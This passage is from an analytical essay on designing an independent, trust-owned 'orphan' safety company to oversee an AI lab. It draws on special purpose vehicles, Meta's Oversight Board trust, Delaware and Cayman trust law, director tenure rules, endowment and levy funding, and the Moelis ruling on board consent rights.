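A similar complaint arose in Ireland over Section 110 companies, which get special tax treatment for holding financial assets. The Dublin law firm Matheson had set up charitable trusts to hold the shares of such companies for its clients. In 2016 it emerged that American funds were using orphaned Section 110 companies to buy distressed Irish loans and pay very little Irish tax on the profits. Stephen Donnelly, a member of the Irish parliament, attacked the use of charities for this purpose. In April 2017 Ireland's Charities Regulator rejected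 the claim that the trusts' financial services were ancillary to their charitable work.

The companies had stayed separate from the funds. Critics complained that the separation was too effective, because it let the funds keep the profits while formally owning nothing. The weak point was the trusts' charitable status, since a trust that exists to hold shares for somebody else's transaction may struggle to persuade a regulator that it is a charity. Some jurisdictions have moved towards trusts for non-charitable purposes instead.

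### Help that no contract requires

Sponsors have often covered the losses of a vehicle's investors, even though legal separation is supposed to protect the sponsor too, since the investors cannot make the sponsor pay.

Gary Gorton and Nicholas Souleles examined this habit in *Special Purpose Vehicles and Securitization* (2005), using data on American banks that sold their credit-card loans to vehicles. When a pool of loans performed badly, the bank would sometimes support it, for example by adding better accounts. The bank could not promise this support in advance, because a binding promise would undermine its claim to have really sold the loans. But if it let one vehicle fail, investors might be unwilling to buy from the next. Gorton and Souleles describe this arrangement as an unwritten agreement that lasts because both sides expect to deal with each other again.

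Investors seem to have priced this in. Gorton and Souleles found that investors demanded higher yields on notes from vehicles whose sponsors had weaker credit ratings. If the vehicles had been wholly separate, the sponsor's own rating should have mattered much less. The link may have other causes, since a weak bank may also make worse loans or collect on them less effectively. Even so, the pattern is hard to explain if investors looked only at the assets.

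This kind of support can weaken the vehicle's independence even though it helps the vehicle. A body that relies on its sponsor's goodwill in bad times has a reason to preserve that goodwill in good times, even if no document mentions the support. The unwritten agreement also left the bank exposed to a risk that its accounts might show as sold.

### Why accountants stopped asking who owns the shares

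Accounting standards had to address the same gap between form and substance. A parent company includes its subsidiaries' assets and debts in its own accounts, and for a long time the main test for including a company was whether the parent held a majority of its votes. That test works badly for a vehicle with $250 of share capital and contracts that leave its shareholder nothing to vote on. Applied literally, it would let a sponsor keep hundreds of millions of dollars of debt off its own accounts by giving away shares worth almost nothing.

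The collapse of Enron, an American energy company that had hidden debts in special purpose vehicles, forced the American accounting standard-setter to change its rules. In 2003 it issued an interpretation known as FIN 46 and, later that year, a revised version, FIN 46R. The interpretation applied to companies that had too little equity to finance themselves, or whose shareholders lacked the usual powers and risks of ownership. The party that would bear most of such a company's expected losses or receive most of its expected surplus had to consolidate it, even if that party owned no shares.

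Looking only at gains and losses had its own weakness, because someone can be exposed to a company's fortunes without having any say in them. Later rules therefore combined exposure with power. The American standard changed in this way in 2009. IFRS 10, the international standard issued in 2011, says that an investor controls another entity if it meets three conditions:

- it has power over the activities that most affect the entity's returns
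- it is exposed to returns that vary with the entity's performance, or has rights to them
- it can use its power to affect those returns.

The bank in the earlier worked example owned no shares in its orphan SPV, but it took about $12 million a year and bore the first $50 million of losses. Under FIN 46R, it would very probably have had to consolidate the SPV. Under IFRS 10, consolidation would also depend on who makes the main decisions. For a pool of loans, the most important decision is usually what to do when borrowers stop paying. If the bank kept control of that decision, it would have both power over the SPV and exposure to its gains and losses, so the SPV would go back on its balance sheet. Northern Rock included Granite in its accounts even though Granite was legally an orphan.

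An accountant applying these rules determines who can direct the company's important activities and who gains or loses from them. The share trustee's reputation and the charity's worthiness don't affect the result. Much the same test could apply to an overseer's independence from a lab.

### What a share trustee would have changed

General Growth is the clearest case in which an orphan structure might have changed the result. The parent used its power as shareholder to replace the managers, and the court let the new managers consider the group's interests because the group was the shareholder. If a trustee had held the shares, and the trust deed had not let the parent instruct the trustee, the parent could not have replaced the managers or used its shareholding to justify their considering the group's interests.

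Orphaning also deals reliably with a sponsor's insolvency. Finnigan and Ward point out that if a parent company fails, its shares in an SPV could pass to its creditors, who might then disrupt the deal. The sponsor of an orphan SPV holds no shares in it for creditors to take.

The other failures would probably have happened even if a trustee had held the shares. Ginsberg bypassed the veto with the help of outside creditors, whom a share trustee could not have stopped. Payless found its director through its law firm, and an orphan's sponsor usually has a similar influence over who supplies the directors. At Weavering, a trust company did hold the voting shares, but it did not resolve to wind up the fund until March 2009, after the money was gone.

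## What happened when Meta built an outside oversight board on a trust?

Meta's Oversight Board is the closest working example of an overseer that nobody owns. It reviews Meta's decisions about individual posts and advises Meta on the rules behind them. A trust owns the company that runs the Board, so Meta has no shares to vote. But Meta chooses the trustees and decides whether to give them more money.

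### From Facebook's money to the Board's members

*Independence With a Purpose*, written by Thomas, Duda and Maurer for business lawyers, describes the original design. In October 2019 Facebook put money into a purpose trust, under a Delaware statute that allows trusts with a stated purpose and no beneficiaries. Facebook could hardly name all its users as beneficiaries, and reviewing a company's decisions about posts is not a charitable purpose in the traditional legal sense. The trust is irrevocable, so Facebook cannot cancel it and take the money back.

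The trust has a corporate trustee and individual trustees. The corporate trustee, at first Brown Brothers Harriman Trust Company of Delaware, holds and invests the money. Facebook appoints the individual trustees to pursue the trust's purpose, and they make most of the decisions that call for judgment. Facebook hired an executive search firm to find the first individual trustees, according to its *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (2019).

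The trustees then formed Oversight Board LLC, a limited liability company whose only member, or owner, is the trust. The individual trustees automatically become managers of the LLC. The LLC is effectively an orphan company, although its owner is a purpose trust and orphan companies used in finance are usually owned by a charitable trust.

The LLC reviews content for Facebook under a service agreement. It contracts separately with the Board's members to do the reviewing, for three-year terms and at most nine years in total. Facebook funds the trust, the trust funds the LLC, and the LLC pays the members, who don't work for Facebook and so don't have to please an employer there. The 2023 charter provides for between 11 and 40 members (Oversight Board, 2023).

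### Who appoints and removes whom

Facebook picked a small group of first members, who helped to choose others. Under the plan in Facebook's *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019), the Board would then take the lead in choosing its own members, and the trust would formally appoint them. The table combines that plan with the current trust agreement, which the Oversight Board (2026) publishes on its website.

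| Position | Who appoints | Who can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate trustee | Meta | More than 66% of the individual trustees, with Meta's consent |
| Individual trustees | Meta | Meta, at set times or after a formal accusation of serious misconduct; a majority of the individual trustees, at any time |
| Chair of the trustees | Meta | Meta, with the consent of a majority of the trustees |
| Board members | The trust, after the Board selects them | The LLC's managers, with the individual trustees' consent |

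The consent in the last row adds little protection, because the individual trustees and the managers who need their consent are the same people. Meta cannot dismiss a Board member itself, but it can replace the people who have that power.

That power has grown. Facebook's *Oversight Board Trust* (2019) normally gave individual trustees five-year terms. Facebook could tell them to resign, with or without cause, only during a six-month period around the end of each term, or about a tenth of the time. By the time of the Oversight Board's *Deed of Amendment* (2023), first terms lasted two years and later terms three.

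The trustees restated the agreement in June 2025 and amended it that December. The agreement now gives Meta a second period for dismissing trustees, at the start of each renewed term. The published text gives its length as "sixtwelve (612) months", apparently because someone changed six to twelve without deleting the old number. If twelve is right, Meta can dismiss a trustee without cause for 18 months of each renewed three-year term.

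The restated agreement also lowers the maximum number of individual trustees from 11 to six and makes the chair easier to replace. Under the October 2020 version, Facebook's *Oversight Board Third Deed of Amendment* (2020), the company could remove a trustee as chair only for failing to follow the rules of the role. The company now needs no reason, provided most of the trustees agree.

The trustees had to approve these changes, and the agreement records only that they thought the changes necessary or advisable for the trust's purpose. The same six people were trustees in August 2023 and June 2025, so Meta does not seem to have dismissed anyone between those dates. It may never need to, because a trustee earns at least $200,000 a year and, like a professional director, may hope to be kept on, which is Meta's decision.

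### The other rights Meta kept

The trustees also need Meta's consent to do any of the following:

- amend the trust agreement or the Board's charter
- adopt a new investment plan for the trust's money
- merge, reorganise or liquidate the LLC
- form another company to pursue the trust's purpose
- move the money to another trust, or the trust to another jurisdiction.

According to Thomas and colleagues, the original design also required Facebook's consent for any term in a Board member's contract that dealt with Facebook's data.

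These rights let Meta veto a change but not make one alone. Some of them protect the Board by making it hard for future trustees to divert its money to another cause. They also make it harder for the Board to expand beyond Meta. In 2023 the trustees widened the trust's purpose to cover other online platforms, and any American person or company may offer money to the trust. But if the trustees wanted a separate company to oversee one of Meta's competitors, Meta could refuse.

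Meta's rights also take priority over the Board's other rules. The June 2025 bylaws rank the governing documents in case of conflict: the trust agreement comes first, then the LLC agreement, the charter and the bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025). The power to replace the trustees is in the trust agreement, so it outranks the charter's promise that members will exercise independent judgment.

### The four channels of control

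The trust most firmly blocked Meta's influence through ownership. If the trustees decide that the trust can no longer fulfil its purpose, the remaining money must go to organisations that protect free expression, which Meta and the trustees choose together. Meta counts as the owner of the trust's assets for American tax purposes and may swap them for other property. But the trustees must first be satisfied that the replacement is worth as much, so Meta cannot use the swap to take money out.

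Meta has no direct say today over who joins the Board, but it has indirect influence because it selects the trustees, who control the members' contracts. The Board is more independent of Meta than most corporate advisory panels are of the companies they advise, but less independent than it would be if the trustees chose their own successors.

The trust protects the money Meta has already given but does not oblige Meta to give more, apart from some insurance premiums. The trustees may send Meta a financial report and recommend further funding, which Meta may provide or refuse in its "sole and absolute discretion". An SPV's directors are in a safer position because they are paid from the SPV's own assets.

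The trust helps the Board least with getting information from Meta. The corporate trustee must send Meta the trust's accounts every month, but the trust agreement doesn't require Meta to show the Board how its platforms work. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* revealed the scale of cross-check, a Facebook programme that gave special treatment to posts by millions of prominent users. The Board then complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about the programme, which Facebook had failed to mention when it referred Donald Trump's suspension to the Board. Owning the LLC outright would not have helped the trustees discover this sooner.

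### A shrinking budget

Meta has made four main funding commitments. The first two were payments into the trust, according to the Oversight Board's announcement of the second. The Star's *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026) gives the terms of the third, and MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* gives the amount of the fourth, citing Reuters.

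| Year | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 2019 | $130 million |
| 2022 | $150 million |
| 2024 | At least $30 million a year for three years |
| 2026 | $13 million, to help keep the Board running through 2028 |

The last commitment followed a threat to the Board's existence. In April 2026 Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta had told members it might stop paying after 2028. Meta had already cut the Board's funding significantly for 2026 and signalled further cuts in 2027 and 2028. Staff were preparing for another round of layoffs. Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its “supreme court”* (2026) connected the news to a year in which Meta had dismantled much of its moderation system and handed more of the work to AI and users.

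Eight weeks later, the Board announced the new money without disclosing the amount. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, its co-chair, Carozza, called it a "top-up" and thanked Meta for supporting a level of outside scrutiny that other companies had not accepted. According to heise's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars*, the 2024 commitment was supposed to last until 2027, so the top-up extends the Board's life by about a year. The $13 million is less than half of the $30 million annual minimum that Meta promised in 2024, although the trust may also have unspent money from earlier payments.

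The trust gave the Board limited protection in this dispute. Meta could not reclaim its past contributions, and the Board had time to negotiate. But the trustees could not make Meta pay for the years after 2028, and during the negotiations Meta could dismiss trustees more easily than ever before.

### Binding rulings and optional advice

Facebook promised in 2019 to treat the Board's rulings on particular posts as binding and to carry them out promptly. In the trust agreement, however, Meta says only that it and its platforms "intend to follow" the Board's decisions on individual content.

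The Board also makes recommendations about Meta's general policies. Meta has to respond within 60 days but usually does not have to comply. According to MediaPost, the Board made more than 300 recommendations between 2020 and 2025, and Meta carried out about 75% of them. That is a high rate for advice, but small wording changes count the same as major reforms, and Meta might have made some of the changes anyway.

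In 2023, the Board reviewed Meta's decision to leave up a Facebook video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his political opponents with violence. The Board issued a binding order to remove the video and a non-binding recommendation to suspend Hun Sen's accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend the accounts.

### The changes of January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its American fact-checking programme, in which outside organisations assessed the accuracy of posts. It would rely instead on Community Notes, which users write and rate, and it would relax its rules on hateful speech. These changes probably affected more posts than almost any of the Board's decisions.

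It is unclear from the public record whether Meta consulted the Board beforehand, but nothing in the Board's powers required it to. Meta decides when to ask the Board for an advisory opinion and is free to ignore the answer. The Board could respond only afterwards. In April 2025, according to The Star, it sharply criticised Meta for "hastily" dismantling its fact-checking operations.

The same issue came up again in September 2026, when Meta planned to test Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries. The Board could again only advise Meta. It accepted that the system could benefit free expression but warned against abolishing independent fact-checks, as the German financial news site FinanzNachrichten reported in *Meta* (2026).

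### The Board in late 2026

The Board has continued to criticise Meta in public since the top-up. In June 2026 it raised "serious questions" about due process in Meta's account bans (MediaPost, *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*, 2026). In October its co-chairs issued a statement about Meta's handling of the Brazilian elections and of the Instagram account of "No Kings", an American protest movement against President Trump. The statement also served as a warning about other elections (Oversight Board, 2026). Meta blamed technical glitches for the removal of content linked to No Kings (Combs, *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*, 2026).

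The Oversight Board's work on AI concerns what people post. MediaPost's *Oversight Board* (2026) reports that in September the Board issued two decisions criticising Meta's protections against deepfakes, especially deepfakes used to harass refugees and women. The Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* describes a case in which Meta had left up a deepfake of a British local politician. The Board found that the video contained hate speech against refugees and overturned Meta's decision.

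Carozza also wrote that the Board would share its lessons with AI developers. That may give the Board some influence, but the trust's purpose is still content governance, which doesn't cover whether Meta should release a new AI model.

### Did the trust make a difference?

People who think the trust worked can point out that Meta's Board has lasted six years, whereas Google closed its advisory council after a week. The Board also survived the change in Meta's attitude to moderation that ended the company's American fact-checking programme. Both the Board and the fact-checkers were outside bodies that Meta paid for and that sometimes embarrassed it, but only the Board had a fund that Meta could not take back. The Board also kept criticising Meta after the company had cut its budget and discussed ending its funding altogether, when a dependent body would have had most reason to keep quiet.

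This is good evidence that the members could speak freely, but weaker evidence that the trust was the reason. Meta may have kept the Board because it was cheap, or because closing it would have brought bad publicity. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the Board softened any criticism or avoided any cases while its funding was in doubt.

The opposing argument is that Meta did not need to silence the Board because it could reduce the Board's influence. It could change its general policies without the Board's agreement, cut the Board's budget year by year and leave the members free to object. On this view, the trust protected the Board's opinions, while Meta still controlled the Board's size and which questions it could decide. The events of 2025 and 2026 fit this account well, but they do not show that the trust failed at what it was designed to do, since Meta never gave the trustees a permanent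 income or power over its policies.

The Board's record also can't tell us whether a company would obey an outside body when doing so was expensive. Removing a post costs Meta almost nothing, but delaying a model could cost a lab a lot of money. When the Board wanted Meta to do something harder, as with Hun Sen's accounts, it could only recommend it, and Meta refused.

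## How would an orphan safety company be set up and paid for?

There is no published plan for an orphan safety company, so the design described here combines ideas from other sources. The legal structure comes from structured finance, and the rules on tenure and funding come mostly from proposals for other kinds of overseer.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to describing an orphan safety company. It sketches an independent foundation or association that would ask labs who can stop a dangerous decision and publish a judgment on each answer. This body would not inspect models or certify that they are safe. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system of approved evaluators whom AI companies would pay for but not choose. Neither proposal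 puts an overseer's shares on trust, but an orphan safety company could borrow rules from both.

### Building the company

The lab would first sign a trust deed and pay money to a share trustee, which would form the company and hold its shares. The company would then hire staff and sign its service contract with the lab. The lab's money would stay in the trust, where people suing the company would find it harder to reach. The trustee would have to pay the company a fixed budget each year, with no more discretion than an SPV has over its waterfall of payments.

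An orphan safety company could reuse several parts of a financing vehicle almost unchanged, including the single issue of shares, the trustee's promises, and the separate records, bank accounts and lawyers. Its constitution would limit it to overseeing AI safety.

Other parts would have to change. Unlike an SPV, a safety company needs employees who can test a model and argue about the results. The share trustee should also have no link to the directors, since it might have to act against one who broke the rules.

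The first directors should take office before the service contract exists, use their own lawyers to negotiate it, and be free to refuse it and publish their reasons. If the lab settled the contracts first, as sponsors of orphan companies do, it could write narrow terms of access and present them to the new board as a finished deal.

The trustee also needs instructions for electing directors, since a trust company knows little about AI. The deed should require the trustee to vote for the candidates the existing directors select, unless a candidate doesn't meet the eligibility rules.

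This trust would own the overseer and have no stake in the lab. By contrast, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares in Anthropic itself, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

### Four legal homes for the shares

A charitable trust usually holds an orphan company's shares, but that arrangement suits a safety company badly. If the trust exists to benefit an unrelated charity, the trustee owes its duties to that charity, and safety appears only in the company's constitution. The lab could try to make AI safety the charitable purpose. But reviewing Facebook's decisions about posts did not count as charitable in the traditional sense, and a regulator might take the same view of reviewing one lab's models. The safety company would have a stronger argument, though, because it would aim to protect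 the public from serious harm.

A purpose trust avoids the question. Delaware's statute, which the General Assembly's *House Bill No. 103* amended in August 2025, allows any declared purpose that is "not impossible of attainment". Overseeing a lab's safety would easily qualify.

Many other American states follow the stricter Uniform Trust Code, a model law that limits most such trusts to 21 years and excludes frivolous or capricious purposes. Thomas and colleagues point out that, on one reading of the code, a trust could fail because it held too much money for its purpose. A lab planning to put $1 billion behind a small company would want to avoid that risk.

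The Cayman Islands offers two alternatives. A STAR trust, named after the Special Trusts (Alternative Regime) law that introduced it, can serve people, purposes or both. An enforcer makes sure the trustee carries out its obligations. In aircraft deals, according to Mourant, the lender can take this role. The lender's equivalent here would be the lab, so the trust deed would have to bar the lab and anyone it pays from being the enforcer.

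A Cayman foundation company, a form available since 2017, can operate without a share trustee because it can exist without shareholders, as long as it has a supervisor to oversee its directors. Strictly speaking, a safety company of this kind would not be an orphan, because it would have no shares to hold on trust. The lab could still control it by choosing the supervisor or reserving powers for itself in the company's constitution.

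| Legal home | Permitted purposes | Duration | Who can sue to enforce the purpose | Can the founder amend or revoke? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charitable trust | Charitable purposes that benefit the public | No limit | Usually the attorney general | Normally only if the deed reserves the power, though Delaware's consent rule also covers charitable trusts |
| Delaware purpose trust | Any purpose that is possible to achieve | No limit | The enforcer and the founder, unless the deed gives one person the exclusive right | Can amend if all the fiduciaries agree, unless the deed forbids it; can revoke only if the deed reserves the power |
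| Cayman STAR trust | Any lawful purpose, charitable or not | No limit | The enforcer | Only if the deed reserves the power |
| Cayman foundation company | Any lawful purpose, charitable or not | No limit | The company, its supervisor and others whom its constitution names | Only if the constitution reserves the power |

Under the Delaware Code's *Administrative Provisions*, the founder of an irrevocable trust can still change it if everyone with fiduciary duties under it, and every beneficiary, agrees or states in writing that they do not object. The change is valid even if it violates a material purpose of the trust. A purpose trust may have no beneficiaries to object, although the 2025 amendments require the consent of any enforcer then serving. A lab that founded a trust might keep this power for as long as the lab existed, rather than for a human lifetime.

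The deed can exclude this procedure, and a safety company's deed should do so in plain terms. It should also switch off three other defaults:

- The founder may sue to enforce the trust, so a lab could take the trustee to court for supposedly straying from its purpose. Giving the enforcer the exclusive right to sue seems to close that route.
- Anyone with a particular interest in the purpose may ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business and trusts court, to appoint or remove an enforcer. A lab would surely claim such an interest.
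- The parties may settle some matters by private agreement, including the removal of a trustee.

The trust deed should keep the enforcer's fiduciary duties. According to Morris Nichols' *Delaware Trust Act 2025 Legislative Update* (2025), a law firm's guide to the changes, an enforcer now has these duties unless the deed provides otherwise. Without them, an enforcer could ignore the trust's purpose with less fear of a lawsuit.

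Delaware law also helps if the purpose fails, for instance because the lab stops developing AI. Under the Delaware Code's *Trusts*, the Court of Chancery then redirects the money in a way that fits the original purpose instead of returning it to the founder, unless the deed names another destination. A safety company's deed might name a charity that funds AI safety research.

For an American lab, a Delaware purpose trust with these changes looks best of the four. The lab's lawyers would know the courts, and Meta's Oversight Board already relies on the same statute. A STAR trust has safer defaults and could work nearly as well, but a lab that moved its safety board to the Cayman Islands would have to persuade the public that it had nothing to hide.

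### Why a professional director would not do

An SPV's professional director has little to decide, but a safety director would have to judge whether a test was good enough, whether the lab had left out an awkward result, and whether a new model raised a danger the contract didn't cover.

A professional director hopes to be chosen again and also has too little time for the job. Someone who holds 100 directorships and works 2,000 hours a year can give each company 20 hours. A corporate services firm could still keep the safety company's accounts and file its annual returns.

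### Choosing the directors

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose five to seven members from different backgrounds:

- AI safety research
- public health, or another field used to accounting for its mistakes
- institutional investment
- law or supervision
- an industry that uses AI.

No lab or fund under review would have a seat. This mix suits a body that judges written answers, but one safety researcher is too few for a board that reviews models. On a board of seven, at least three directors should be able to question technical work in detail on dangerous capabilities, security and methods for monitoring AI agents. The others could have experience in law, investigations, public health and risk management in a hazardous industry.

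Schuett and colleagues consider the choice of the first directors particularly important and suggest that a formation committee could make it. The lab could pay for this committee, but universities, scientific academies and public bodies should nominate most of its members. The directors would fill later vacancies themselves.

Schuett and colleagues also found that none of the existing external boards seemed to require full-time work. Axon's ethics board had only two official meetings a year. Part-time directors might be enough for a safety company if they had a permanent technical staff, but the chair and at least one technical director should probably work full time. Otherwise the directors would depend on their staff almost as heavily as an ordinary board depends on management.

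### Terms and removal

In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, Caputo (2024) looked to American government agencies for ways to protect safety teams inside labs. Governors of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president can remove them only for cause. When Caputo wrote, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had almost none of this protection. OpenAI's leadership appointed its members, membership rotated every year, and OpenAI's published framework did not restrict their removal. Caputo recommended removal protections, mandatory ratification of appointments by the board of directors, and separate funding.

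Those protections suit an outside company at least as well, but 14 years is too long in a field where technical knowledge goes out of date so quickly. A single seven-year term is a reasonable compromise, with one of the seven seats opening each year. The first directors would serve terms of one to seven years to start the rotation. Even a lab that influenced every new appointment would need four years to gain a majority. Under the three-year terms that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, it could gain one in about two years.

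Directors could serve only one term, so they could not hope for reappointment. That would remove one source of the auditioning bias that Ellias and colleagues described among bankruptcy directors, though a director might still hope for a job at the lab.

Caputo accepts that American courts have become more hostile to independent agencies, citing the Supreme Court's decision in *Seila Law v. CFPB*. That case concerned the president's constitutional power over the executive branch and does not limit what a private company may promise its directors.

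The other directors could remove a colleague only for cause, such as serious misconduct, long absence or a breach of the conflict-of-interest rules, and never for an unpopular vote. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let a simple majority of the other members remove someone. Requiring five of the remaining six would make it harder for a group friendly to the lab to expel a critic, but also harder to remove a director who had misbehaved.

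### Shares and later jobs

Directors, senior staff and their immediate families should own no shares or options in the lab. Kalkar and colleagues would have evaluators with such holdings step aside from reviewing that company. That works for a firm with many clients, but the safety company would review only one lab, so a director who stepped aside would have nothing left to do. The ban should also cover shares in rival labs, since their owners might profit if the lab were delayed. It could exempt broad index funds, which are hard to avoid and give each investor only a tiny stake.

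The company should sell the lab nothing but oversight. If it earned more from consulting than from oversight, it would have a reason to keep the lab happy. Kalkar and colleagues would bar evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate, much as American law stops auditors from providing certain other services to the companies they audit.

Later employment is harder to control. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a cooling-off period before members of a supervisory team can work for a lab, but do not say how long it should last. Three years would cover roughly the period in which a director's contacts and inside knowledge are most valuable. The company might have to pay former directors for part of that time.

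The ban might not survive a legal challenge in California, which voids most contracts that stop people from taking a job. A promise by the lab not to hire former directors could fail for the same reason. At a minimum, the company should publish where its directors and senior staff go next.

Strict rules about past employment could exclude qualified people, because, as Rosenbacke and colleagues warn, those with the skills to supervise a lab have often worked for one. The company could apply the five-year look-back used in finance to all its directors and a shorter one, perhaps two years, to its technical staff. It should also drop the exception for people supplied by corporate services firms.

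### The price of independence

Suppose that the company needs $40 million a year. The figure is an assumption, and the company might divide it like this:

| Use | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| 60 technical staff at an average cost of $400,000 | $24.0 million |
| Computing and outside tests | $8.0 million |
| Seven directors at an average of $400,000 | $2.8 million |
| Legal work, security and administration | $3.2 million |
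| Reserve for retests and incidents | $2.0 million |

This is more than comparable bodies have spent or asked for. Schuett and colleagues put the budget of Meta's Oversight Board at $20 million a year. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) proposes a body to watch public sources for signs that humans are losing control of AI, and suggests a budget of about $50 million for that body's first two to three years. A safety company would need more than either if it tested models itself, and it might still struggle to match salaries at leading labs.

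An endowment could pay this budget forever. If its investments earn 4% a year after inflation, the amount needed is the annual budget divided by the return:

$40 million ÷ 0.04 = $1 billion

The size of the endowment depends heavily on the assumptions. At a 3% return, it would have to be about $1.33 billion. If the return were 4% but the company's costs grew 2% a year faster than inflation, which is plausible given the competition for AI researchers, the company could spend only 2% of the endowment in the first year. The endowment would then have to be $2 billion.

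Prepaying a fixed term costs much less. The lab has to deposit enough to cover five yearly payments, and the money not yet spent earns the same 4%:

$40 million × (1 − 1.04⁻⁵) ÷ 0.04 ≈ $178 million

This formula assumes that the trustee pays each budget at the end of the year. Paying at the beginning would raise the deposit to about $185 million.

A leading lab could afford any of these sums. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That is about $185 million a day, so five years of oversight would cost roughly one day's revenue, and a $1 billion endowment between five and six days'. Anthropic made an operating loss that quarter, but it had also signed computing deals worth up to $517 billion in the 11 months to August 2026, according to an estimate that Rosenbacke and colleagues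 cite. The endowment would equal about 0.2% of that amount.

For a lab of this size, the main drawback of an independent overseer is the loss of control. A much smaller developer might be unable to afford its own and would have to share one.

### When the lab stops paying

The four ways of funding the company differ most after it has made a decision that the lab dislikes.

| Funding | What the lab pays | What happens if it stops |
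|---|---|---|
| Yearly fee | $40 million a year | The company must cut staff or close within months, unless it can enforce the contract |
| Five years prepaid | $178 million at the start | The company carries on until the term ends, then has no income |
| Endowment | $1 billion once | The budget does not change |
| Industry levy with a 20% cap | Up to $8 million a year | The company loses up to a fifth of its income, unless it can recover the debt |

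A yearly fee gives the lab the most leverage. If the lab didn't pay, the company could sue, but it would have to pay its lawyers while its income had stopped. The lab might also look for a more agreeable overseer. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with the period before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that failed to get a top rating for its securities from one agency could go to another.

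Prepayment delays the threat. If the lab broke off relations after two years, the trust would still hold about $111 million, enough for the remaining three years. The directors could speak freely in the early years but would have more reason to be cautious as renewal approached. Meta's Oversight Board reached that position in 2026.

The lab could reduce this problem by topping up the fund every year so that it always held enough money for five years. After the initial $178 million, each top-up would cost about $33 million, because the fund's investment income would cover the rest of the budget. If the lab stopped paying, the company could keep running for five years. It could use that time to finish its reviews, tell the public what had happened and look for other funders.

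An endowment removes the threat altogether. Caputo notes that the Federal Reserve has similar protection, because it funds itself with interest from government securities and does not have to ask Congress for money. But an endowment would also prevent anyone from cutting the budget of a board that had become lazy or incompetent.

An endowment also has to avoid assets that give the overseer a conflict of interest. A lab short of cash might offer its own shares, but the overseer would then lose money whenever it delayed a valuable model. Shares in other AI companies could create a similar conflict. Facebook, now Meta, gave its trust a conservative investment plan and a veto to itself over changes to the plan. A lab could invest as cautiously without keeping a veto.

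A levy would spread the cost across the industry. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose capping each contributor's share at 20% of the funding and collecting two years' funding before their proposed body publishes its first judgment. The cap requires at least five contributors, so it cannot work for a company that oversees a single lab and relies on it for funding. If there were only five contributors and one withdrew, the other four would each supply 25%, which exceeds the cap.

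Kalkar and colleagues think payment has to be compulsory. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American public companies. The law requires those companies to pay it a fee, and it can take legal action against any that refuse. Kalkar and colleagues would also require AI companies to pay in advance, and would keep a protected reserve for repeat tests and investigations that no funder could veto. This is the strongest arrangement for an overseer of several labs, but it needs legislation.

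A lab acting alone could start with the rolling five-year fund. The deed could commit the lab to building the fund up to a full endowment by a fixed date, and let any future compulsory levy count towards that commitment. If the lab broke its promise, the company would still have up to five years' money to sue it.

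## What could give the safety company power over a lab it does not own?

A share trustee gives the safety company no power over the lab. Unless a government intervenes, only the lab can grant the power to stop a release. It can do so by signing a contract, issuing a special share, or placing itself under a nonprofit parent whose safety committee can give it orders. Anthropic has issued a special share, and OpenAI has a nonprofit parent. No lab is known to have given an outside body a contractual veto over releases, but a long lawsuit about an investment bank shows what might happen to such a veto.

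Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law determines how much control either could hand to an outsider.

### How much control a board can give away

Section 141(a) of the Delaware General Corporation Law puts a corporation's business under the direction of its board, unless the statute or the corporation's charter provides otherwise. Stockholders cannot give the directors orders. Whether to release a model is a management decision, so it belongs to the board.

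Boards still limit their own freedom all the time. For example, a company that borrows from a bank often promises not to borrow more elsewhere. It is hard to say when such promises go so far that the directors have given away their job.

The investment bank Moelis & Company tested that limit. Just before its stock-market listing in 2014, it signed an agreement with Ken Moelis, its founder, chief executive and majority stockholder at the time. The bank needed his consent for 18 kinds of decision, including borrowing, issuing shares, approving the budget and appointing senior officers. A pension fund that owned shares challenged the agreement nearly nine years later, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis*.

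In February 2024 Vice Chancellor Travis Laster of the Court of Chancery ruled for the pension fund. He first asked whether the agreement was an ordinary commercial contract or an arrangement for governing the company. Courts usually uphold commercial contracts, because their restrictions support some other exchange, such as a loan. A governance arrangement is invalid if it very substantially removes the directors' duty to use their own judgment. Laster struck down the consent rights because the board could do almost nothing important without the founder's approval. He upheld the founder's right to propose candidates for the board.

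Laster added that the company could have achieved most of this lawfully by writing the rights into its charter or attaching them to a special class of preferred stock.

The company won on appeal because of that observation. In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reasoned that the agreement was at most voidable, not void, because a charter amendment could have created the same rights, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* (2026). A void agreement never has any legal effect and can be challenged at any time, whereas a voidable one stands until a court sets it aside. Challengers lose the right to contest a voidable agreement if they wait too long, as the pension fund had.

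The Supreme Court did not decide whether the agreement had improperly restricted the board, according to Governance Intelligence's *Delaware Supreme Court reversal on Moelis case to reshape stockholder agreement risk* (2026). The ruling therefore protects old agreements better than new ones. Moelis & Company had argued that the fund sued more than three years after the agreement began, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Moelis’ Void/Voidable Distinction May Affect Advance Notice Bylaw Challenges*. A stockholder who disliked a lab's new release veto could sue sooner, and might persuade a court to adopt Laster's reasoning.

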